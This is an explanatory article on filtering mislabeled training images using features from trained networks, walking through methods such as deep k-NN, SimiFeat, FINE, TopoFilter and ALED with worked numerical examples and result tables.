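# Filtering mislabeled training images with features from a trained network, compared with training methods that tolerate label noise

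## What are mislabeled training examples, and what can be done about them?

A mislabeled training example is one whose label names the wrong class, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". Image classifiers learn from labeled images, and deep neural networks, the standard type of classifier, can fit wrong labels as well as right ones. One broad remedy is to find the suspect examples, delete them and train on the rest. The other is to keep every example and change the training so that wrong labels do less damage.

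An image's given label is the label it comes with, and its true label is the class it shows. A dataset has label noise when the two differ for some images, and its noise rate is the share of images that are mislabeled. For example, a set of 50,000 images with 5,000 wrong labels has a noise rate of 10%.

The true label is hard to define for some images. If 99 people in 100 would call a blurry animal a cat, the label "dog" could be an error or a minority opinion. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, define a label as wrong if its true probability, given the image, falls below a chosen threshold. Nobody knows that probability in practice, so in most experiments researchers treat a benchmark's original labels as the truth and corrupt some of them on purpose.

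### From pixels to class scores

A network that sorts images into ten classes receives a 32-by-32-pixel color photograph of a cat as 3,072 numbers, three color intensities per pixel. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the second-to-last layer produces a much shorter list, 512 numbers in the widely used ResNet-18. These numbers are the image's features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, which makes features useful for spotting labels that do not fit.

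The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. The results are the class scores, or logits, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the cat photograph gets a score of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The probabilities are then 57% for cat, 21% for dog and about 3% for each of the rest, so the network predicts "cat". Training compares these probabilities with the given label using a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the given label's probability. The loss is 0.57 if the given label is "cat" and 1.57 if it is "dog". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, so a wrong label raises the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class for this photograph.

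### Memorization

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit pure noise perfectly. In the same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn real patterns before they fit the noise. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes both findings. Fitting individual wrong labels is called memorization, and it usually happens late in training.

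In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after changing 40% of the labels to random wrong digits. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The network then still predicted the true digit for about 96% of the training images with wrong labels. By epoch 20 it had memorized half of the wrong labels. By epoch 200 it had memorized 98% of them, and test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%.

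Fitting a few thousand mislabeled training images hurts accuracy on new ones because the network has to bend the boundary between classes around each mislabeled image. If it learns to output "dog" for one particular cat, it will also output "dog" for new cats that fall on the wrong side of the bend. The final accuracies of Baygorrea and Gomes's network are consistent with this. At noise rates of 20, 40 and 60%, it ended at 85.5, 65.9 and 43.0%, each a little above the share of correct labels (80, 60 and 40%). Accuracy would be roughly the same if every test digit were given the label of some similar training digit.

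Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, observed the same shift from structure to memorization beyond this small network and MNIST, which is an easy dataset. They found it on small photographs, with three kinds of network and with both human and artificial labeling errors.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, use the gradient, which determines each weight update, to explain why a network fits correct labels before wrong ones. Each example pulls on the score of its given class with a force proportional to one minus the probability that the network currently assigns to that class. Early in training the network fits no example well, so all examples pull with similar force and the correctly labeled majority dominates the updates. Once the network gives a correctly labeled cat a cat probability of 99%, that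 example's pull has shrunk to 0.01. A cat mislabeled "dog", to which the network gives a dog probability of 1%, pulls with a force of 0.99. The wrong labels come to dominate the updates, and the network fits them. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier with two classes, provided the data have enough dimensions.

### Kinds of label noise

Artificial noise is popular because the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong. The simplest kind is symmetric noise, which replaces a fixed fraction of the labels with classes drawn uniformly at random. With ten classes and 20% noise, an image of a cat keeps its label with probability 80% and is relabeled "dog" with probability 2.2%, the same as for "truck". This example excludes the true class from the draw, but some papers include it. A tenth of the "corrupted" labels are then still correct, and a nominal noise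 rate of 40% is really 36%. Noise rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

In asymmetric noise, or pair-flip noise, some images in each class are given the label of one fixed other class. For example, a fifth of the cat images might be labeled "dog" and none "truck". In some versions, dog images are also labeled "cat"; in others, each class is mislabeled as the next one on the list. Experimenters normally keep the rate below 50%, because above that most cat images would be labeled "dog" and no one could tell from the data which label was correct.

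Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of a labeling error depends on the image as well as its class. For example, a cat might be mislabeled as a dog 40% of the time when it is curled up with its back to the camera, but almost never when it is facing the camera.

Human errors mostly look like this last kind. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to label small photographs and found that the errors did not depend only on the class. The workers also confused some classes more than others. In some versions of the labels, trucks and automobiles were swapped 25 to 30% of the time, and mislabeled animals were mostly labeled as other animals. Averaged over images, the pattern was asymmetric noise with a small amount of symmetric noise. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999, list subjective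 judgment, data-entry errors and inadequate information as sources of such errors. For example, a worker who labels a cat as a dog may have clicked the wrong button, or may have been unable to make out the animal in an image 32 pixels wide.

### The datasets

A handful of image collections appear again and again in this field.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Researchers usually add artificial noise to its training labels.
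- CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Deleting examples costs more here.
- CIFAR-10N is Wei and colleagues' relabeling of the CIFAR-10 training images, with three crowd workers per image. A majority vote of the three is wrong for 9.0% of images, and one worker's label for 17.2%. The "worst" version has 40.2% wrong labels, but only because it picks a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one. It is a stress test made of human errors, and no ordinary labeling process would produce it.
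- Clothing1M holds a million pictures from shopping websites in 14 classes. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, took the labels from keywords in the sellers' text, and about 38% of them are wrong. The dataset also has hand-checked labels: 47,570 for training, 14,313 for validation and 10,526 for testing.
- Food-101N has 310,000 pictures of 101 dishes, which Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *CleanNet*, gathered from search engines and review sites. They estimate that 20% of the labels are wrong. For about 60,000 images a person has checked whether the given label is right, a cheaper task than finding the correct one.

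Even benchmarks assumed to be clean contain labeling errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten well-known test sets for wrong labels. They used confident learning, which compares the given labels with class probabilities from models that were not trained on those examples. Crowd workers then reviewed the flagged items and confirmed about half as errors. From these results, the researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets, with rates of 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for ImageNet.

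The figure is given as "at least" because human judges never saw the errors that the detector missed. For ImageNet, the true figure seems to be about twice as high. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The error rate is still uncertain. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new annotation with an earlier one, which puts the error rate at 15.7%, and found that the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. CIFAR-10 has far fewer errors. Guo finds that 0.8% of its test labels differ from the most common of about 50 human votes, so it is reasonable to treat its original labels as the truth, though less reasonable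 to do so for CIFAR-100.

### Delete the suspects or train on everything

A filter flags training labels as wrong. It typically scores how suspicious each label is and flags those above a threshold. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, point out that this detection step is independent of what follows, so one can delete the flagged examples, relabel them, or keep the images and ignore their labels. The simplest choice is to delete them and retrain as usual. Noise-robust training has no separate cleaning stage. It may change the loss, correct for how classes get confused, or favor some examples over others during training.

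The standing objection to deleting suspect examples is that an unusual example can look exactly like a mislabeled one. An image of a hairless cat labeled "cat" looks unlike most other cat images, but a classifier could learn from it that some cats are hairless. Guo's data cover 103 classifiers, 66 of which had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet. All 66 disagreed with the given label on 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images. About 61% of those labels were wrong. The other 39% were right, although many of those images showed several objects. Unanimous disagreement is therefore strong evidence of an error, but a filter that relied on it would still discard many correctly labeled images.

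Filtering is much older than deep learning. Brodley and Friedl trace it to Wilson, who in 1972 kept an example only if the vote of its three nearest neighbors matched its label. The remaining examples then served as the reference set for a classifier that gives each new example the label of its nearest neighbor. Tomek extended this in 1976 by repeating the filtering with more and more neighbors.

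Brodley and Friedl's contribution was a filtering method that works with any learning algorithm. They split the training set into parts, train several different classifiers on all parts but one, and apply them to the part left out, so that no classifier is used to check a label it was trained on. A majority filter deletes an example if more than half of the classifiers predict a different label. A consensus filter deletes it only if all of them do. On five datasets, filtering improved final accuracy at noise rates of up to 30%.

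The majority filter deletes more correctly labeled examples than the consensus filter but misses fewer mislabeled ones. Suppose three classifiers each reject 10% of the correct labels and accept 20% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. The majority filter then deletes 2.8% of the correctly labeled examples and misses 10.4% of the mislabeled ones, while the consensus filter deletes only 0.1% and misses 48.8%. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend consensus when data are scarce and majority when they are plentiful. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same unusual images, so voting helps less than this arithmetic suggests.

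Newer filters often replace the hand-made measurements of that era with features from an off-the-shelf network, one already trained on other data. Many also use a clean validation set, a small set of examples with trusted labels kept apart from the noisy ones, to train the detector, calibrate its threshold or tune the whole procedure's settings. Trusted labels take human work to produce, so Pickler and colleagues tune their models on noisy validation labels instead.

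### Scoring a filter

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 200 of them with wrong labels, and a filter flags 240.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 740 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 180 out of 240, or 75%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the filter flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.82, and is low if either one is low. For example, a filter that flagged all 1,000 images would have perfect recall but a precision of 20%, giving an F1 of 0.33.

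The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged labels that are correct, averaged over many repetitions with fresh data. In the table, 60 of the 240 flagged labels are correct, a share of 25%, which equals one minus the precision. Some filters come with a guarantee that the false discovery rate stays below a chosen limit.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, whereas AUC depends only on how the scores rank the labels. It is the probability that a random wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 200 wrong and 800 right labels, there are 160,000 such pairs. If the scores took only two values, flagged and not flagged, and each tied pair counted as half, the AUC for the table would be 0.91.

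A filter can have a high AUC but poor precision when label errors are rare. If the same filter is applied to 1,000 images of which only 20 are mislabeled, and it again flags 90% of the mislabeled images and 7.5% of the correctly labeled ones, its AUC is still 0.91. But it now flags 18 mislabeled images and about 74 correctly labeled ones, so its precision drops from 75% to about 20%.

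## How can features show that a label is wrong?

A wrong label doesn't change what an image looks like, so if a network's features are good, a cat labeled "dog" has features similar to those of other cats, most of which are labeled "cat". Feature-based filters search for this mismatch. Some compare an image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbors, the images whose features are most similar. Others estimate the region each class occupies in feature space and flag images that fall outside the region for their label.

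Feature-based filtering methods assume that images with similar features usually have the same true class. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) formalizes this assumption as $(k, \delta_k)$ label clusterability, which holds for a dataset if each image and its $k$ nearest neighbors all belong to the same true class with probability at least $1-\delta_k$. So $\delta_k$ is an upper bound on how often a neighborhood contains more than one true class. It is above zero because some images are ambiguous and because imperfect features place some dogs next to cats. It also grows with $k$, since 50 neighbors are more likely than 5 to include an image from another class.

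Real features often fail this strict condition. Zhu and colleagues found that only 64% of CIFAR-10 neighborhoods were pure when they used features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Filters can still work well on such features, because one dog among ten cats doesn't change which label is most common.

### How many neighbors to ask

Neighbors of the same class help only if their labels go wrong independently. Zhu and colleagues assume that an image and its neighbors all have the same chances of each labeling error, so that their labels amount to repeated labelings of a single image. With two classes and a noise rate of at most $e$, the most common label among an image and its $k$ neighbors is then correct with probability at least

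$$(1-\delta_k)\sum_{m=0}^{k'}\binom{k+1}{m}e^m(1-e)^{k+1-m},$$

where $k'$ is the largest whole number below $(k+1)/2$. The sum is the chance that fewer than half of the $k+1$ labels are wrong. For ten neighbors it is 98.8% at a noise rate of 20% and 75% at 40%.

Using more neighbors increases the sum but decreases the first factor, the share of neighborhoods that are pure. At 40% noise, going from 5 neighbors to 20 raises the sum from 54% to 83%. But if 80% of the 5-neighbor neighborhoods are pure and fewer than about 53% of the 20-neighbor ones are, the guarantee gets worse. Zhu and colleagues chose ten neighbors for their CIFAR experiments.

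With more than two classes, the distribution of wrong labels matters a lot. Under 60% symmetric noise with ten classes, 40% of cats keep the label "cat" and fewer than 7% get any one other label, so "cat" is usually still the most common label. Under 40% pair-flip noise, 60% of cats are labeled "cat" and 40% "dog", a smaller margin even though fewer labels are wrong.

### Deep k-NN filtering

Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, apply Wilson's nearest-neighbor rule of 1972 to the outputs of a preliminary network. They measure distance between logits rather than between the features one layer earlier. Their method takes a noisy training set and, if available, a small trusted set:

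1. Decide whether the preliminary network should train on the trusted data alone or on everything.
2. Train it on the chosen data.
3. For each noisy example, find the $k$ examples with the closest logits and take their most common label.
4. Delete the example if its own label is different.
5. Train a new network of the same design on the remaining examples plus the trusted set.

Step 1 is a small experiment to decide which images the preliminary network trains on. Suppose that 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, or 2,500, have trusted labels. The procedure splits these 70/30 into 1,750 for training and 750 for checking. It trains one network on the 1,750 images and another on the same images plus the 47,500 noisy ones. If the second network does better on the 750 held-out images, the preliminary network trains on all 50,000. Otherwise it trains on only the 2,500 trusted images.

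This protects the filter against extreme noise. At a low noise rate, training on the noisy images helps, because 1,750 images are too few to train a network well. If every label is random, the noisy images can only do harm. Bahri and colleagues tested noise rates from 0 to 100%, so the choice of whether to train on them mattered. However, the test measures classification accuracy, which isn't quite the same as the quality of the neighborhoods the filter relies on.

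Without trusted data there is nothing to test on, and the preliminary network has to learn from the noisy labels, some of which it may memorize. Once it outputs "dog" for a cat mislabeled as a dog, the cat has dog-like logits and dogs for neighbors, so the wrong label passes the vote. This seems to hurt detection in practice. Zhu and colleagues ran their own version of deep k-NN on crowdsourced CIFAR-10 labels, about 16% of them wrong, and got an F1 of 0.56. A vote among neighbors reached 0.82 when the features came from a network trained without labels.

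For image datasets, Bahri and colleagues set $k$ to 500, and they suggest that a fixed, medium-sized value like this works for most large datasets. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so even with perfect features, an image's 500 nearest neighbors cannot all belong to its class. Without trusted data, the filter did no better on CIFAR-100 than most competing methods. Bahri and colleagues suspect that the 100-dimensional logit space is the cause, but the small class size seems at least as likely.

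### What happens when wrong labels sit close together

Bahri and colleagues also proved a guarantee for problems with two classes (their Theorem 1). It assumes a sample of correctly drawn examples plus a set of wrongly labeled points, which may lie anywhere, and applies only to images for which one class is clearly more probable than the other. With high probability, for all such images at once, the neighbors' vote agrees with the given label exactly when that label is the more probable class, so the filter would delete every wrong label and no right ones among these images.

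The theorem requires class probabilities that change smoothly across the space and data that leave no part of it nearly empty. It also restricts $k$. Too few neighbors make the vote a matter of luck, so $k$ has to exceed a multiple of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of correctly drawn examples. Too many neighbors reach into regions where the other class is more probable, or take in too many wrong labels. The limit that comes from the wrong labels is proportional to

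$$S^D\, n,$$

where $S$ is the smallest distance between any two wrongly labeled points and $D$ is the number of dimensions.

A vote among nearest neighbors can identify wrong labels that are spread out, because correct labels outnumber them in a small neighborhood, but it fails when wrong labels are packed together and each one's nearest neighbors share its error. In the theorem, tighter packing means a smaller $S$, which lowers the upper limit on $k$. If $S$ is small enough, the upper limit falls below the lower limit and no value of $k$ is permitted. The upper limit shrinks faster when there are more dimensions, and with CIFAR-10's ten logits, halving $S$ divides it by 1,024.

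$S$ overstates clustering because a single pair of mislabeled near-duplicates makes it tiny, even though two wrong labels hardly affect a vote among 500 neighbors. But simulation supports the general point that wrong labels do more harm when they are clustered. Bahri and colleagues drew 100 correctly labeled points from two overlapping clouds in the plane and added 100 wrongly labeled points on a square grid. As they tightened the grid, the accuracy of a ten-neighbor vote fell, and they needed more correct examples to bring it back to 90%.

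Human errors can easily cluster like this. Suppose annotators mistake cats for dogs mainly when the cats are curled up. The nearest neighbors of such an image are other curled-up cats. If 40% of them are labeled "dog", the vote is still usually correct, but if 60% are, the filter keeps the wrong labels and deletes the right ones. Adding more curled-up cats to the dataset makes it do this more consistently.

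Confusion between fixed pairs of classes is a milder version of the problem, because the mislabeled images in a region all have the same wrong label. Bahri and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They found it competitive or better when wrong labels were spread over all classes, but weaker when each class was confused with one other.

Shubham, Karjol and colleagues (2026) extend this theory in *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data*. They study cutstats, an older score that adds up an image's label disagreements with its neighbors, giving closer neighbors more weight. It then compares the total with what random labels would give. With ten balanced classes and ten equally distant neighbors, random labels would produce nine disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95. An image with two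 disagreements is 7.4 standard deviations below that average, so its label looks correct. An image with nine disagreements scores zero, because its neighbors are no more likely to share its label than images picked at random.

They also derive a formula for how much noise is left after a filter keeps only the labels that match the neighbors' vote. With two classes, a noise rate of 20% and a vote that is right 90% of the time, 2.7% of the kept labels are wrong. If the vote is right only 70% of the time, 9.7% are wrong. The formula assumes that the vote's mistakes are unrelated to the labeling errors, which is not true for the curled-up cats.

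Shubham and colleagues show that once the feature space has enough dimensions, no value of $k$ satisfies the conditions of the guarantee. They propose using features that stay the same under changes that don't affect the class, such as a rotation, so that all versions of an image map to the same point. In practice, neighbor votes do work on features with hundreds of dimensions, perhaps because real images vary along far fewer directions, though the theorem doesn't establish this explanation.

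### SimiFeat, by vote or by ranking

SimiFeat, the filter of Zhu and colleagues, involves no training on the noisy labels. It takes features from a fixed network, which may be an off-the-shelf one like CLIP or one trained on the same images without their labels. The procedure is:

1. Apply a small random change to each image, as in ordinary data augmentation, and compute its features.
2. Find the ten nearest neighbors of each image and record the share of each class among the eleven labels, the image's own included.
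3. Flag suspicious labels, either by vote or by ranking.
4. Repeat this 21 times with new random changes, and finally flag the labels that were suspicious in at least 11 of the rounds.

The vote flags an image if the most common class among its neighbors differs from its given label. It needs no estimate of the noise rate, but a 6-to-5 majority counts the same as a unanimous one, even though a single neighbor could reverse it.

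The ranking asks how well the neighbors support each label and flags the least supported ones. Let $\hat y$ be the list of class shares from step 2. The score of the given label $j$ is the cosine of the angle between $\hat y$ and a list with a 1 for class $j$ and 0 elsewhere, which comes to

$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat y_j}{\sqrt{\hat y_1^2 + \dots + \hat y_K^2}}.$$

It may seem simpler to rank by $\hat y_j$ itself, the share of labels that agree with the given one. Zhu and colleagues have an example where this goes wrong. Here it is with three photographs that all show cats:

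| Photograph | Given label | Shares of cat, dog, truck | Share of given label | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat (right) | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | dog (wrong) | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | cat (right) | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

By raw share, C is the most suspicious photograph, although its label is right and is the most common one in its neighborhood. B looks safer because 40% of the labels around it are "dog", but the other 60% are "cat". The raw share ignores how strong the rival classes are. The cosine accounts for them by dividing the share by a number that is larger when the labels concentrate on a few classes. This divisor is 0.72 for B and 0.58 for C, which gives cosines of 0.55 for B (from a share of 0.40) and 0.59 for C (from 0.34), so B now ranks as the most suspicious.

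SimiFeat ranks only images with the same given label, so it would never compare B with A and C. But the numbers would be the same if C were a dog correctly labeled "dog" with 34% "dog" labels around it. The cosine can also rank images in the wrong order. If 51% of the labels around B were "cat" and 49% were "dog", B's wrong label would score 0.69, higher than C's correct one.

A ranking also needs a cutoff. SimiFeat estimates what share of the labels in each given class is wrong and flags that share, starting from the lowest scores. The estimate comes from an earlier method, the HOC estimator, which works out how common each true class is and how often its labels are right, using only features and given labels. Bayes' rule does the rest:

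$$P(\text{true } j \mid \text{labeled } j) = \frac{P(\text{labeled } j \mid \text{true } j)\,P(\text{true } j)}{P(\text{labeled } j)}.$$

Suppose that 10% of 50,000 images are cats, 80% of the cats have the label "cat", and 9% of all images have that label. A "cat" label is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.09, or 89%. That makes 500 of the 4,500 "cat" labels wrong, so SimiFeat flags the 500 with the lowest scores.

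Even a perfect ranking leads to mistakes if the estimated share of wrong labels is off. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the estimate is 15%, a third of the flagged labels are correct. Neither ranking nor voting was clearly better in the experiments. With features learned from unlabeled images, ranking had the higher F1 on CIFAR-10 under all four kinds of noise tested. On CIFAR-100, voting was ahead under asymmetric and instance-dependent noise.

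### Looking at the whole class

A neighbor vote uses only a small region of feature space. Other filters fit a simple shape to the features of all images with the same label and flag the images that don't fit it.

Kim, Ko and colleagues, in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*, represent each class by a direction. For each label, they sum the matrices $zz^\top$ over the feature vectors $z$ of the images with that label and take the first eigenvector $u$ of the sum. This is the direction along which those features are largest overall. An image's score is $(u^\top z)^2$, which is high if its features point the same way as those of most images with its label. The method then fits a mixture of two bell curves to each class's scores and keeps the images that probably belong to the curve with the higher mean, so it doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

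Suppose the features have two dimensions, with all cats at (1, 0) and all dogs at (0, 1). Of 100 images labeled "cat", 80 are cats and 20 are dogs. The eigenvector is (1, 0), so cats score 1 and dogs score 0. If the dogs were instead at (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees from the cats, they would pull the eigenvector 7 degrees toward themselves. Cats would then score 0.99 and dogs 0.62, and with some random variation in the features, the two groups would start to overlap.

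Kim and colleagues' theorem describes the same behavior. Their bound on the eigenvector's error grows as the ratio of wrong to right labels in the class rises and as the directions of the two true classes get closer. FINE therefore works best when the confused classes look very different, which is a drawback for human errors because people mostly confuse classes that look alike. FINE takes little compute, since an eigenvector computed from 1% of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the one from the full set.

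TopoFilter, introduced in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), links two images if either is among the other's nearest neighbors, then removes every link between images with different given labels. For each label it keeps only the largest connected group, so a class need not lie along one direction. A cat image labeled "dog" that sits among correctly labeled cats loses its links to them, and the filter discards it.

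A single link is enough to attach a cluster of wrongly labeled images to the main group, so TopoFilter also removes the group's outer layer. It keeps an image only if at least a share $\zeta$ of its nearest neighbors among the kept images have its label. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, a network trained with this step reached 62.0% accuracy, against 57.3% with the connected groups alone. Every five epochs, the filter selects images using the current features, and the network trains on those images until the next selection, so the network and the selection improve together.

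Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the kept labels are purer than the original ones and the filter keeps nearly all images whose label is probable enough. The proof requires $\zeta$ to be above one half, and higher still if one class is mislabeled more often than the other. If 30% of cats have the label "dog" and no dogs have the label "cat", $\zeta$ has to exceed 0.65. The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the class, so it doesn't cover the curled-up cats. The largest-group rule deletes detached clusters of correctly labeled hairless cats as well as detached clusters of mislabeled dogs.

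### ALED and its 33.8%

ALED, from January 2026, assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, built it for medical images and for two classes at a time. It starts from the features of a network trained on the noisy labels. The next steps are:

1. Compute the average features of each given class, and project all images onto the line between the two averages and onto a few random directions. This discards most of the dimensions, and with them much of the noise in the features.
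2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each given class with the minimum covariance determinant method, which relies on the most tightly packed subset of the points. Outliers, including most wrong labels, then have little influence.
3. Repeat with new random directions, ten times in all, and average the resulting densities.
4. Flag an image if its density under the other class is more than twice its density under the given one.

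Chaudhry and colleagues gave wrong labels to 5% of the images in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50. ALED found 80% of the wrong labels, while confident learning found 17%. ALED's precision was lower, at 79% compared with 91% for confident learning.

For the main result, they raised the share of wrong labels to 10% in both the training and validation sets. They fine-tuned the network, deleted the flagged images from both sets, reset the network and fine-tuned it again on the remaining images. Over 50 trials, this cut errors on a clean test set by 33.8%. Cleaning with confident learning cut them by 6.2%, and a version of confident learning that uses features cut them by 13.5%.

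The 33.8% is a relative reduction, so 100 test errors would become about 66. Some of it may have come from the cleaner validation set, because the procedure keeps the epoch that scores best on that set. Much of the advantage over confident learning also seems to come from the threshold. Chaudhry and colleagues note that confident learning often ranked the labels about as well as ALED did, but flagged far fewer of them. A looser threshold for confident learning might have closed much of the gap.

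ALED depends on the clouds of features being roughly Gaussian. Its advantage over other methods shrank when the networks started from random weights, which Chaudhry and colleagues attribute to features that fit this assumption less well. On BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training images, ALED found 4 to 7% of the wrong labels, while confident learning found almost none. For problems with more than two classes, ALED has to run once per class, comparing that class with all the others.

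### Trusted neighbors and combined scores

If some trusted labels are available, the training labels can be checked against them. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, take the $k$ most similar examples from a trusted set of about 1,000 and score a training label by the fraction that have the same label. Other wrong labels in the training set then don't directly affect the score, but they can still distort the features, which come from a network trained on them.

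The tests used the language model BERT on text rather than images. On web search snippets in eight categories with 5% wrong labels, the cosine version of the score detected random errors with 85.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 47.6% when Dang and colleagues instead changed the labels of examples that lay close together. Clustered errors remain a serious problem even when the voters are reliable, presumably because the network learns to place the whole cluster with the wrong class.

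Detection was also worse on film reviews (65.0% with 5% random errors), which have only two classes. Dang and colleagues had expected this because they calculate that, in a well-trained network with $N$ classes, two examples with the same label are about $N-1$ times as similar as two with different labels. The factor is 7 for the snippets and 1 for the reviews. The results are weak evidence for this explanation, since the two datasets differ in many other ways. The calculation also concerns the labels that the network has learned to predict, so once the network has memorized a wrong label, the example would be similar to the wrong class.

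Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, published in June, combine several kinds of evidence. They train a network on the noisy labels, starting from pretrained weights, and give each image up to three scores:

- Neighbor disagreement is the share of nearest neighbors with a different label. The number of neighbors is the square root of the size of the given class, about 71 for CIFAR-10.
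- Distance to the center is the cosine distance to the nearest of $K$ cluster centers, where $K$ is the number of classes. The clustering ignores the labels.
- Training error is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the given label, averaged over all epochs and then rescaled within each class. If the network gives a photograph 90% for cat and 10% for dog, the error is 0.14 for the label "cat" and 1.27 for "dog".

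The filter then uses a mixture of two Gaussians to divide the images into two groups. It deletes the group with more neighbor disagreement or, if it uses all three scores, the group with more training error. Nobody has to choose a threshold or know the noise rate.

Unlike the other scores, the distance score on its own measures how unusual an image is and gives little evidence of whether its label is wrong. A typical cat labeled "dog" lies close to the center of the cat cluster, so its distance is small and the score doesn't flag the wrong label. A correctly labeled hairless cat, however, may lie far from every center.

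The tests used only symmetric noise. The results are for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet50, each given as precision and then recall, in percent. Confident learning used a smaller network, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

| Noise rate | Disagreement and distance | All three scores | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.1 / 96.8 | 34.5 / 99.4 | 52.9 / 93.7 |
| 10% | 69.4 / 96.2 | 60.6 / 98.1 | 62.5 / 94.0 |
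| 20% | 85.3 / 94.5 | 87.5 / 94.0 | 67.3 / 93.1 |
| 40% | 95.8 / 94.9 | 95.8 / 94.9 | 72.4 / 90.3 |

At 5% noise, the three-score filter deletes all but about 15 of the 2,500 wrong labels, but it also deletes roughly 4,700 correct labels. Without the training-error score, it would delete about 2,800 correct labels. But on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding that score raised precision from 63% to 92% at 20% noise.

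Precision is low at low noise rates partly because the mixture automatically divides the images into two groups, whether or not the data contain two. When wrong labels are rare, the suspicious group fills up with correctly labeled images that are merely hard to classify. On ImageNet-100 at 5% noise, the two-score filter removed nearly a quarter of the dataset, including about 25,000 images with supposedly correct labels and 6,500 with wrong ones. Some of those 25,000 were probably real errors, since many of ImageNet's original labels are wrong. But Fang and colleagues found that retraining on the filtered data lowered accuracy in several low-noise settings, and they suspect the filter had removed useful hard examples.

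## Which network should supply the features?

A feature-based filter can take its features from four kinds of network:

- A network trained on the noisy labels, as in deep k-NN and ALED. It has learned the classes in question, but it may also have memorized wrong labels.
- A network trained on the same images without their labels. In SimCLR, a common method, the network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of one photograph and different features for different photographs. Wrong labels can't affect it, but it also has no way to learn which differences between images matter for the classes.
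- A network pretrained on other labeled data, usually ImageNet. It has learned to tell classes apart, though not necessarily the ones in the noisy dataset.
- An image-text model such as CLIP. Because it learned from pictures and their captions, it can also compare an image directly with the name of a class.

CLIP is the strongest of the practical choices on CIFAR, but no source is best everywhere.

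### Eight networks, one filter

Zhu and colleagues ran SimiFeat, their filter based on ten nearest neighbors, with features from eight networks. The table gives the F1 of its ranking version on crowdsourced labels. About 16% of these labels are wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100. As before, a neighborhood is pure if all its images share a true class.

| Network trained on | Pure, CIFAR-10 | F1, CIFAR-10 | Pure, CIFAR-100 | F1, CIFAR-100 |
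|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-18) | 36% | 0.75 | 11% | 0.75 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-34) | 48% | 0.80 | 16% | 0.77 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 46% | 0.78 | 16% | 0.77 |
| Images and captions (CLIP) | 64% | 0.87 | 20% | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 without labels | 69% | 0.83 | 3% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 with true labels | 99% | 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 without labels | 19% | 0.60 | 22% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 with true labels | 19% | 0.60 | 89% | 0.93 |

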